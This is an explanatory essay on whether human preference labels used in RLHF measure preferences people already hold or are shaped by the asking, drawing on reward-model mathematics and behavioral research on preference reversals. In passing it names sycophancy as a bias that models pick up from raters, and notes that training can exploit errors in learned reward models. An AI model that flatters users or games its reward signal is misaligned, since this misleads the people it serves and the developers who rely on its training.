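# How Asking People for Their Preferences Changes the Preferences Being Measured

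## How preference labels are collected and how asking can alter them

Developers of AI assistants have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people. Someone reads two outputs from a model and picks the better one, and the developer uses many of these judgments to train or test the model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would probably prefer. The people who judge outputs are called raters, whether they are paid, volunteer, or just use the product. A preference label is one recorded judgment, either that one output is better than another or that a single output deserves a certain score. Elicitation is the whole procedure used to get that judgment, including the question, the options shown, the interface, and the order of presentation.

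Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt the usual assumption among developers that preference labels can safely be treated as measurements of what people value. They cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. If raters do the same, some of what a model learns from their labels is an effect of asking them.

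### One label, from prompt to assistant

Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped answering messages, and asks whether to turn up at the sister's house. The model produces two answers. Answer A suggests sending one short letter and then being patient. Answer B suggests going, and lists things to say at the door. A rater who works for a data vendor sees the answers side by side. She finds A kinder and B more useful, and considers them nearly equal overall. The rating scale has eight positions, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint. She picks the fourth, which records the weakest preference for A.

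In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert describes an eight-point preference scale from early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and notes that an even number of steps rules out ties. For training, the developers reduced the eight positions to a binary signal, which records that the rater preferred A to B but not her hesitation or her reasons.

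The stored labels train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual way to fit those numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their hidden scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. The rater picked A, so training widens the gap a little. If she had picked B, training would have narrowed it, with an update more than twice as large, because the size of the update is proportional to the predicted probability of the choice she did not make (0.31 when she picks A, 0.69 when she picks B).

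The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate scores from vote shares. If 69 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is 0.8, whether all 100 lean slightly toward A or 69 love it and 31 loathe it. *CSPF* (2026), a paper on judging outputs that no program can check, makes a related criticism that reward models of this kind combine several qualities into one score, so a rise in the total can hide a fall in one of them.

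The last step is to train the assistant against the reward model. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, gives the standard objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant in training and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the assistant for moving far from the behavior of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the assistant as it was before this stage. After enough rounds and enough labels like hers, the assistant's answers to worried siblings become more like A.

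In one working pipeline, Cohere generated two answers to each prompt at different settings of randomness and asked annotators to rate each answer separately. It kept only the pairs whose ratings differed. When the better answer fell short of the top rating, the annotator also rewrote it, and Cohere added the rewrite to the data as another candidate. It used the same pairs to train both the assistant and the reward model. Cohere later used some ties to record indifference. For its most trusted pairs, it set the reward model's training target to 0.999 when there was a clear winner and 0.5 when there was a tie.

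Lambert explains that when raters judge every turn of a conversation, the conversation usually continues from the answer they chose, so an early choice determines which answers they compare later. Raters also work from long instructions full of corner cases and priorities, and the first weeks of a typical six-week contract go to calibration. By the time they produce labels that count, they have presumably absorbed much of the buyer's idea of a good answer alongside their own.

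### Where people still do the comparing

In mathematics and programming, a program can often score a response by checking whether the result matches the correct answer or the tests pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends such checkable rewards wherever the task permits them. A program returns the same score every time and uses very little compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. The guide acknowledges that such checks mostly can't measure open-ended helpfulness. Cohere divided its work roughly this way, using checkable rewards for mathematics and code and preference pairs for safety and multilingual ability. Code also involved preference pairs, which covered style and documentation while unit tests checked correctness.

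The other substitute for a rater is a language model that acts as judge. Cohere used such judges to check newly generated mathematics problems and their solutions. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents that must repair damage on a computer, describes two ways to score repair plans. A developer can give a language model a written rubric and have it score the plans, or collect human choices under the same rubric, store each one as 0 or 1, and train a reward model on them. The reward model learns from raters how much weight to give each criterion, whereas the judge's weighting comes from its pretraining.

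Developers' recent documents confirm that people still contribute to preference data, but rarely disclose how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes crowd workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Anthropic repeated the statement in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the European disclosure for Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus. Anthropic may also train on chats that users report through the thumbs and feedback buttons, but it does not say whether the thumb itself becomes a label. Google's European disclosure for Gemini (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

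OpenAI is vaguer about preference labels. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and data that vendors and experienced professionals created, but does not mention preference labels. Its system card for GPT-5.5 refers to information from users, human trainers and researchers, which could include such labels.

Evaluation has moved further toward automation. Anthropic bases much of its alignment assessment of Opus 5 on an automated behavioral audit, and the internal safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card come from automated tests. But Google DeepMind (2026) reports human evaluations alongside automated ones for its Gemini 3.5 audio models. Cohere had specially trained annotators compare Command A with rival models in blind tests, and visitors to the public site Arena still vote between pairs of models.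 Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can personalize Gemini by tuning it on their own feedback. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human labels may matter less as other kinds of reward spread, but still consider them central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. If they are right, other rewards have displaced human comparisons mainly on questions of fact. Human comparisons are still used where people's views are hardest to determine, which is also where asking probably affects those views most.

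### What a question can do to a preference

Measurement reactivity is a change that measuring causes in the thing measured or in its report. For example, pressing a gauge onto a tire lets out a little air, so the gauge reads slightly below the tire's original pressure. Measuring people can have more kinds of effects, and it helps to distinguish three cases because they call for different remedies.

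A question can distort how someone reports a preference without changing the preference itself. For example, a guest who finds the soup too salty might call it delicious when the host asks, then tell the truth when a friend asks on the way home.

Asking people about a preference can change it. Suppose a couple has chosen a gray paint, and the shop assistant asks them to compare it with another gray. When they hold the two cards together, they notice a green tinge in the one they chose, and now they can't stand it. If someone asks them next week, they will say they want the other gray, and that will accurately describe their new preference.

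A question can also produce an answer where there was no preference. For example, an airport washroom might have a panel by the exit with four faces, from smiling to frowning, for rating the visit. A traveler who has given the washroom no thought presses the nearest face. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

Any of these could explain the label in the sister example. The rater may have liked B but marked A because her instructions favor caution. She may have started to care about gentleness only because answer A brought it to her attention. Or she may have had no view about other people's sisters and pressed a button to get to the next item. The database entry is the same in each case. To tell them apart, a developer has to ask again, either a week later, in different words, or without the instructions. Even then, the results can mislead, since a rater with no view who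 always presses the left-hand button will look consistent as long as the answers stay in the same positions.

Some effects can also fit more than one case. Anchoring, the pull of a judgment toward a value or option seen beforehand, might change only what a person says, or it might change what the person wants.

Ghafouri and colleagues give a likely example of a distorted report from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One rater twice scored an answer that merely repeated the prompt, once giving it 47 and once giving it 1. The researchers think the 1 was the rater's real opinion and suspect that the rater read carelessly when giving the 47. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the ratings alone.

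### Noise, bias and the honest rater

Some errors in preference labels are noise, which averages out over many labels, while others are bias, which pushes labels in one direction and remains in the average. Suppose an answer deserves 60 out of 100 by the raters' own standards. A distracted rater gives it 52 and a cheerful one gives it 67, but the average over a thousand raters settles near 60. If a neat layout adds eight points to every score, the average settles near 68 instead, and adding raters only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

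Developers can turn some biases, such as a preference for the answer on the left, into noise by randomizing which side each answer appears on. This doesn't help with a preference for longer answers, because length doesn't depend on position. Lambert lists the preference for length among the known biases in preference data, along with a tendency to judge answers by their opening words and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with what they already believe. How much of these biases a model picks up depends on the mathematics of training as well as on the raters.

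Preference labels can be biased even after a developer screens out dishonest and inattentive raters. An honest, attentive rater looks for her preference and reports what she finds, but she may have had no preference before the question came, or looking for it may have changed it. She also cannot report a tie if the screen has no option for one. Lambert mentions that users can take a reasoning model to be less intelligent when it replies too fast, even though they want their answers sooner. Those users are sincere and attentive, but the timing of the reply still affects their judgment.

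Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking twice will not reveal the mismatch.

Some direct evidence suggests that screening is not enough. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who gave clearly different scores to closely similar items in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They report that these inconsistencies persisted even among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer could not have identified these raters in advance. The evidence is limited because the researchers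 used software to match items by similarity of meaning, with a looser threshold for PluriHarms, so some of the gaps in scores may reflect real differences between the prompts.

When raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views, their disagreement is mostly random and averaging their labels recovers the signal. Ghafouri and colleagues think many labeling tasks come close to meeting these conditions, especially those with a clear difference in quality. Choosing between a sound answer and a garbled one is probably such a task, but comparing answers about whether to visit a sister who has gone silent probably is not.

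Researchers disagree about what a label measures in the harder cases. Some hold that people already have preferences before they are asked, and that labels record them with errors that better questions and statistics can correct. Others hold that the question helps create the preference, so there may be no earlier preference for the label to match. Still others conclude that since asking will shape people's preferences anyway, it should help them form preferences they would stand by on reflection.

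## The view that labels are imperfect readings of preferences people already have

Suppose the rater in the sister example sees the same two answers a week later and picks B instead of A. People who think labels record existing preferences can still hold that she had one. She may have valued A slightly more on both days, and a headache or a hasty reading may have tipped her toward B on the second. Similarly, a person has a definite weight even if a bathroom scale's readings vary by a pound or two.

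### A stable value and a random disturbance

Louis Leon Thurstone, an American psychologist, put this idea into mathematical form in the 1920s. Each option has a fixed value $v$ for a person, but each time she considers it she perceives that value plus a random disturbance $\varepsilon$. She picks whichever option looks better at that moment, so she picks A whenever the disturbances don't outweigh the difference in value:

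$$P(A \succ B) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < v_A - v_B)$$

Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone assumed that the disturbances were normally distributed. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a similar rule from a different assumption, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. For two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

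The model can account for a lot of inconsistency even when preferences stay fixed. At the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example, if the disturbances on the two days are independent, the chance that the rater gives different answers is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 43%. With a gap of 3, she picks A 95% of the time and gives different answers only 9% of the time. A developer can test the model by checking its predictions. Reversals should be common between close options and rare between distant ones, and raters should switch from A to B about as often as from B to A. If far more of them switched in one direction than the other, independent disturbances around fixed values could not explain it.

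Ghafouri and colleagues criticize this view but agree that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A and train on it. They object that the developer cannot tell from the percentage alone what produced it. A rater who has thought hard and finds two answers equally good will choose A half the time, and so will a rater who has no opinion and clicks at random. The formula assigns both a gap of zero. If a third rater chooses A 75% of the time because A usually appears on the left, the formula assigns her a preference for A.

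### Preferences that people discover

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are through practice, feedback and choices with something at stake. The hypothesis attributes early inconsistency to inexperience, whereas a fixed value with a random disturbance doesn't explain why newcomers to a task might be less consistent than experienced people. For example, a woman who has just moved to a city might alternate between two routes to work for a month, then settle on the hilly one because she can't bear waiting at the junction on the other. On Plott's hypothesis, she had that dislike all along and discovered it by commuting.

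Plott works in a tradition that studies individuals mainly to understand markets, committees and other groups. People who choose in a market get a lot of correction, because a trader who overpays loses money and can do better next time. In laboratory markets, the experimenter can also set participants' preferences, for example by promising one participant $5 for a token and another $3, and then check their behavior against those preferences. Plott's *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* acknowledges in its abstract that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

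Raters get much less of this help. The rater in the sister example never learns whether the user wrote the letter or how the sister took it. Most of her feedback comes during calibration, so if her answers become steadier, it may be because she has discovered her own preferences or because she has learned the buyer's. The hypothesis better supports labels from people who act on the answers, such as a user who follows a recipe and then eats the result. Whether raters' preferences settle with practice is an empirical question.

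### Rankings that no framing reverses

A developer who doesn't want to wait for preferences to settle, or to guess how the noise is distributed, can use the method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), which extracts a ranking from inconsistent choices without explaining the inconsistency. Bernheim and Rangel define a person's welfare by her choices and make no claim about whether hidden preferences lie behind them. But someone who believes that a stable ranking underlies the labels can use their method to find the part of that ranking that no known distortion reverses.

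They describe each choice by the set of available options $X$ and an ancillary condition $d$, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't count in judging which option is better. Their examples include the time of the choice, the way someone presents the options, and exposure to an anchor. To separate ancillary conditions from properties of the options, they suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a friend picks it for you, so color is a property of the car. By this test, screen position is an ancillary condition for preference labels, because the user who eventually gets the answer doesn't see it on the left or right of a comparison. Length is a property of the answer, because the user also has to read all of it.

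Their relation, written $P^*$, ranks $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x,y \in X$$

Here $C(X,d)$ is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Suppose the user with the silent sister could also get answer C, which advises her to communicate openly and says nothing else. A rater judges every combination of the three answers, in two orders, and makes these choices:

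| Answers on screen | Her choice, order A, B, C | Her choice, order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

She never picks C when A or B is available, so both rank above C. Between A and B, she picks whichever comes first, so those two have no ranking.

Choosing whichever response comes first is different from rating the two as tied. If a developer set the reward model's target for A and B to 0.5, the model would learn to give them equal scores, and any small improvement to A should then raise its score above B's. A rater who chooses by order would still pick B over a slightly better A whenever B came first.

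Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking is never circular. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, a rater shown all three could pick none of them, because each would be ruled out by another. Raters do pick something, so the ranking can't be circular. But the proof relies on choices from the full set, and preference data consist mostly of pairs. A rater might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, and a developer with only those three labels would get a circular ranking. If the developer then learned that the rater picks A from all three, the ranking would no longer be circular, because A and C would be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs than theirs.

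The word "never" makes the relation fragile. If the rater accidentally clicks C once when all three answers are on the screen, both of her rankings disappear. Under the Bradley–Terry formula every option has some chance of winning, so with enough repetitions the relation would rank nothing. A developer could relax the definition by reading "never" as "at most 5% of the time". Circles would still be rare, because a circle would need at least 20 options for the shares to add up to 100% when each option gets at most 5% of the picks in a choice among them all. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but they want the analyst to justify each deletion.

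The relation is most useful when framing has only a small effect. Suppose a rater scores answers by adding their clarity to $d$ times their warmth, and the examples she saw earlier can shift $d$ anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. An answer with clarity 6 and warmth 4 always beats one with clarity 7 and warmth 1. But it loses to an answer with clarity 8 and warmth 1 when $d$ is 0.5 (8 to 8.5) and wins when $d$ is 1.5 (12 to 9.5), so the relation does not rank that pair. If $d$ varied only between 0.8 and 1.2, the first answer would always win. Bernheim and Rangel prove the general result that as such anomalies shrink, their criterion approaches the standard one. A developer who has evidence that framing effects are small can therefore largely ignore them.

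### Better noise models

Machine-learning researchers usually take the statistical route. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count it among the advantages of asking people for feedback that a system can choose its questions so as to separate preferences from "irrelevant noise". The phrase assumes that there are two things to separate. On that assumption, if labels are messier than the plain Bradley–Terry formula allows, the remedy is a richer formula, such as

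$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta_j(r_A-r_B)+b_j s]}}$$

Here $\beta_j$ measures how closely rater $j$'s choices follow the scores, $b_j$ is how strongly she favors the left-hand answer, and $s$ is 1 when A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. If A's score is 0.8 higher and neither rater favors a side, a careful rater with $\beta_j = 2$ picks A 83% of the time, and an erratic one with $\beta_j = 0.5$ picks it 60% of the time. During training, the erratic rater's labels move the scores less. Developers can add terms for particular items or topics.

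Collecting more labels can also reduce error. If raters share a preference and each has a 69% chance of reporting it, a majority of five is right 82% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%, provided that their errors are independent. Many comparisons don't need extra labels because one output is plainly better. Even in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues use to criticize the standard assumption, raters mostly recognize plain differences. The data include pairs of prompts from PluriHarms in which one prompt should count as more harmful than the other. Raters scored the wrong prompt as more harmful by over 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 31 of 392 observations.

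If a developer estimates the noise term $\beta_j$ from how often a rater agrees with everyone else, a rater who consistently prefers B when most people prefer A will look erratic, and training will give her labels less weight. The developer has to show the same person the same items again to tell a dissenter from a careless rater. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include such repeats.

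Ghafouri and colleagues regard richer noise models as the strongest form of the standard view, and agree that developers could build them. They reply that a label from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, while a label from someone who responds to framing does contain information as long as the framing stays fixed, and that a single noise distribution does not distinguish the two cases. They add that the inconsistency they found tends toward permissive judgments of harm, which symmetric noise would not produce. The first point seems weaker than the second, because a noise model that varies by topic could give almost no weight to a rater's labels where she has no opinion. A tendency shared by many raters is harder to remove, because the developer has to use something other than the data to decide which part of it is distortion.

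### The rational agent inside the rater

All of these remedies assume that removing the distortion would reveal an underlying preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there always is one. They criticize fellow economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. In their view, this amounts to imagining a rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. In the random utility formula, the inner agent would supply $v$ and the shell would supply $\varepsilon$. Economists who reason this way assume that the inner agent is rational without explaining its psychology.

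One example is a 1990 experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who chose between receiving the mug and receiving money valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so the difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is wrong. There is also no obvious reason to treat their average, $5.12, as the true value.

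Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. If the reasons for cake and for fruit settle the choice, he will follow them. If they don't, the display can still affect him, because he feels drawn to whatever is at the front and breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent the missing part, which would hardly count as a preference Joe had all along.

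Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably misread it, because everyone can rank the tariffs by cost. A rater who prefers a garbled answer to a sound one has probably made a mistake too, but the rater choosing between a letter and a visit is more like Joe.

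They consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar to the one they criticize, and find its basic ranking unhelpful because it leaves so many pairs unranked. But their objection to hidden preferences applies mainly when an analyst discards choices as impaired. The ranking itself does not depend on an inner agent, and it would leave Joe's cake and fruit unranked, which is the conclusion their own argument supports.

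Bernheim gave the best reply when he revised the framework in 2016. He points out that the usual definition of a mistake is circular. Analysts identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and they infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. He instead defines a mistake as a choice that rests on a misunderstanding of the options. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best and pears least, and she takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas. If she looked inside, she would take the red one. An analyst can therefore call her choice a mistake without assuming that she has a more rational inner self.

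The same test works for labels. A rater makes Norma's mistake if she picks the longer answer because she assumes it is more thorough, but would change her mind after reading it properly. If she has read both answers and likes detail, her choice is not a mistake of this kind, even if the developer would prefer shorter answers. Developers can reduce such mistakes by giving raters time and checking facts for them. For the conflicts that remain, Bernheim recommends accepting a range. If someone's price for an object varies between $3 and $5 with the framing, and none of those choices rests on a misunderstanding, the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

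Someone who accepts this reply can keep much of the practice of learning from labels, but must give up the claim that every label is a reading of a preference that already existed. Bernheim calls true preferences fictions that are useful in models but shouldn't be taken literally. He finds it more plausible that people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can depend on the context.

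## The view that the question helps to make the preference

If people decide how much each consideration matters only when someone asks them, the way of asking can change their answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence that this happens. It opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says a pitch is nothing until he calls it. People who treat labels as imperfect readings of a preference agree with the first umpire. Slovic thinks the evidence better fits the third umpire's view.

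On this view, people have many considerations that bear on a choice but often no finished ranking of the options. Slovic cites *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, for the idea that people facing a complicated decision put an answer together on the spot rather than look up their preference on a "master list". Their method depends on the task. They may start from a number in front of them and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or consider only the quality that matters most to them.

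Suppose the rater in the sister example would give answer A 8 out of 10 for kindness and 5 for usefulness, and answer B 7 for kindness and 9 for usefulness. Kindness matters most to her, so when she sees the answers side by side, she may choose A because it is kinder. If the developer asks her to score each answer separately out of 20, she may add the two ratings and give A 13 and B 16. She has read both answers properly and judged their kindness and usefulness the same way in both tasks. Because she combined those judgments differently, it isn't clear which result is her preference.

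### Choosing a bet and pricing a bet

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student with a fixed value for each bet should ask more for the one he chose.

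Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) set a higher selling price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students weren't choosing at random between bets they found equal, because 65% of them never described a preference as "slight", and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

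Two more experiments tested how far the result depended on the setup. In one, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. In the other, 14 students played for real money, and a roulette wheel settled the bets. They went through the choices and prices three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. The shares below are out of all the pairs in each experiment.

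| Choice and price | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: chose the safe bet, priced it higher | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| *b*: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| *c*: chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| *d*: chose the long shot, priced it higher | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |

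### Why random error doesn't explain the reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. Suppose that in a share $p$ of cases a student truly prefers the safe bet, that he misreports his preference with probability $r$ when choosing, and that he misreports it with probability $s$ when pricing. He can then choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher in two ways. He may prefer the safe bet and slip only in pricing, or prefer the long shot and slip only in choosing:

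$$b = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$$

The other three shares have similar formulas, and together they give

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The right-hand side is about 0.29 with the figures from the first experiment. But $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25, its value when $p$ is one half, so no true share of preferences fits the data. Even if $p$ were one half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common under the model, whereas students made one kind 14 times as often as the other.

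This rules out only errors that don't depend on which bet the student prefers. A more elaborate model of error could do better by allowing, for example, that people have little room to overprice a bet that can pay at most $4 and plenty of room to overprice one that can pay $16. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining random choice with an effect of the way people respond, so the type of question still matters in their account.

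The experiment with buying prices suggests why. Across its 49 pairs of bets, students attended to different features when choosing than when pricing. They chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses made no such difference to their prices. The size of the winnings affected their prices but not their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude that someone who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually by too little, whereas someone who compares two bets has no such starting point.

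One student in the real-money experiment was offered the same two bets three times, and each time he chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he always priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safe bet. In the interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic later released, Lichtenstein shows him how he could lose points this way. He buys the long shot from her for 550, swaps it for the safe bet he prefers, and sells her that for 401. He is now 149 points poorer and holds neither bet, and she could repeat the trades. He sees the point, but he won't say that he would be happier playing the long shot, and he feels it would be wrong to price it below 400.

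A developer who only ever asked this student to choose between the bets would get the same answer every time, and would not learn that he ranked them the other way when he priced them. So even if most people answer a question the same way twice, that is only weak evidence that their preference exists independently of the question.

### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

Slovic reports similar results from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in one pair asked a higher price for the long shot. Economists were still suspicious. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) say they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. (Plott later proposed that people discover stable preferences through practice.) They worked from thirteen possible objections,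 including that people behave oddly because psychologists are running the experiment. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott added real incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for income, and had economists run the sessions.

Later attempts with larger stakes and clearer instructions also failed to remove preference reversals. But reversals shrank or disappeared in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent, including some that Grether and Cox (1996) studied in *The preference reversal phenomenon*. According to Plott's hypothesis, these traders discovered what they had wanted all along. But losing money for being inconsistent would also teach people to be consistent even if they had no earlier ranking to discover.

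Someone who believes in existing preferences can also reply that one of the two tasks measures them badly. The choices might reveal the true preference and the prices might distort it. Slovic describes a 1990 experiment that gives this some support. He, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people a choice between each bet and a fixed sum of money, which let them trace each reversal to its cause. Nearly two-thirds came from people pricing the long shot at more than the amount they would take in its place, and only 10% came from circular choices.

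Slovic warns that choices don't measure preferences accurately either, because they have their own bias. In another experiment he describes, people compared two highway safety programs, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think that choosing leads people to rely on the most important quality, partly because that is easy to justify, while matching the programs makes them work out a trade-off.

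Reversals also occur without risk. In the 1990 study, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the $2,500. In a 1993 experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues, participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher price on the computer; 41% reversed in this way. Developers of AI systems collect both choices between answers and separate scores for each answer. If the results carry over, the same raters' choices and scores will sometimes favor different answers.

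### Answers drawn from a store of considerations

Political scientists had a similar puzzle. Many people answer the same question differently a few months apart, and trivial changes to a questionnaire can shift the results. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains both facts by dropping the assumption that most people have an opinion as specific as the question. It assumes instead that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues, and it calls an idea that favors one side a consideration. People answer with the average of the considerations that come to mind when they are asked, and they are more likely to think of those they have used recently.

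Suppose the rater in the sister example has ten considerations about relatives who stop answering. Six favor sending a letter (A) and four favor a visit (B). Each time she is asked, she thinks of three and goes with the majority. One week she thinks that people need space, that a visit can feel like an ambush, and that letters are easy to ignore. Two of the three favor the letter, so she picks A. A week later she thinks of the first and third again, but also that the sister might be ill. Now two of the three favor the visit, so she picks B, even though her ten considerations haven't changed.

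There are 120 ways to draw three considerations from ten, and 80 of them favor A, so she picks A 67% of the time. Two independent draws give opposite answers 44% of the time. A rater with a fixed preference and a random disturbance gives almost the same figures (69% and 43%, at the gap of 0.8 used earlier). A developer therefore can't tell which account is right by asking her again under the same conditions.

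They differ when something changes what comes to mind. If the previous item was about a man who had stopped answering because he was ill, the rater is certain to think that the sister might be ill, and she draws two more considerations from the other nine. A wins only if both favor the letter, which happens in 15 of the 36 possible pairs. Her chance of picking A falls from 67% to 42%. Every rater who saw the items in that order would shift in the same direction, so collecting more labels in the same order would not correct the shift.

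It is reasonable to say that the rater's real preference is the balance of the whole store, six to four for the letter, and that the previous item distorted it, if the store is fixed and every consideration deserves equal weight. But she may never have thought that a visit could feel like an ambush until she read it in answer A, in which case reading the answers added to the store. There is also no obvious reason why her worry about illness should count exactly as much as her worry about being a nuisance. She would have to decide how much each one counts, and Slovic thinks people do this only when someone asks.

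### Priorities people state and answers they reward

Most of this evidence is decades old and concerns bets and politics. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a working paper, uses the PRISM dataset to compare people's stated priorities for AI models with the scores they gave to AI answers. Before chatting, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI model, such as being factual, safe, creative or helpful, from 0 to 100. In each conversation, up to four models then answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

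The researchers compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal or disclaimer language subtracted 2.1. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

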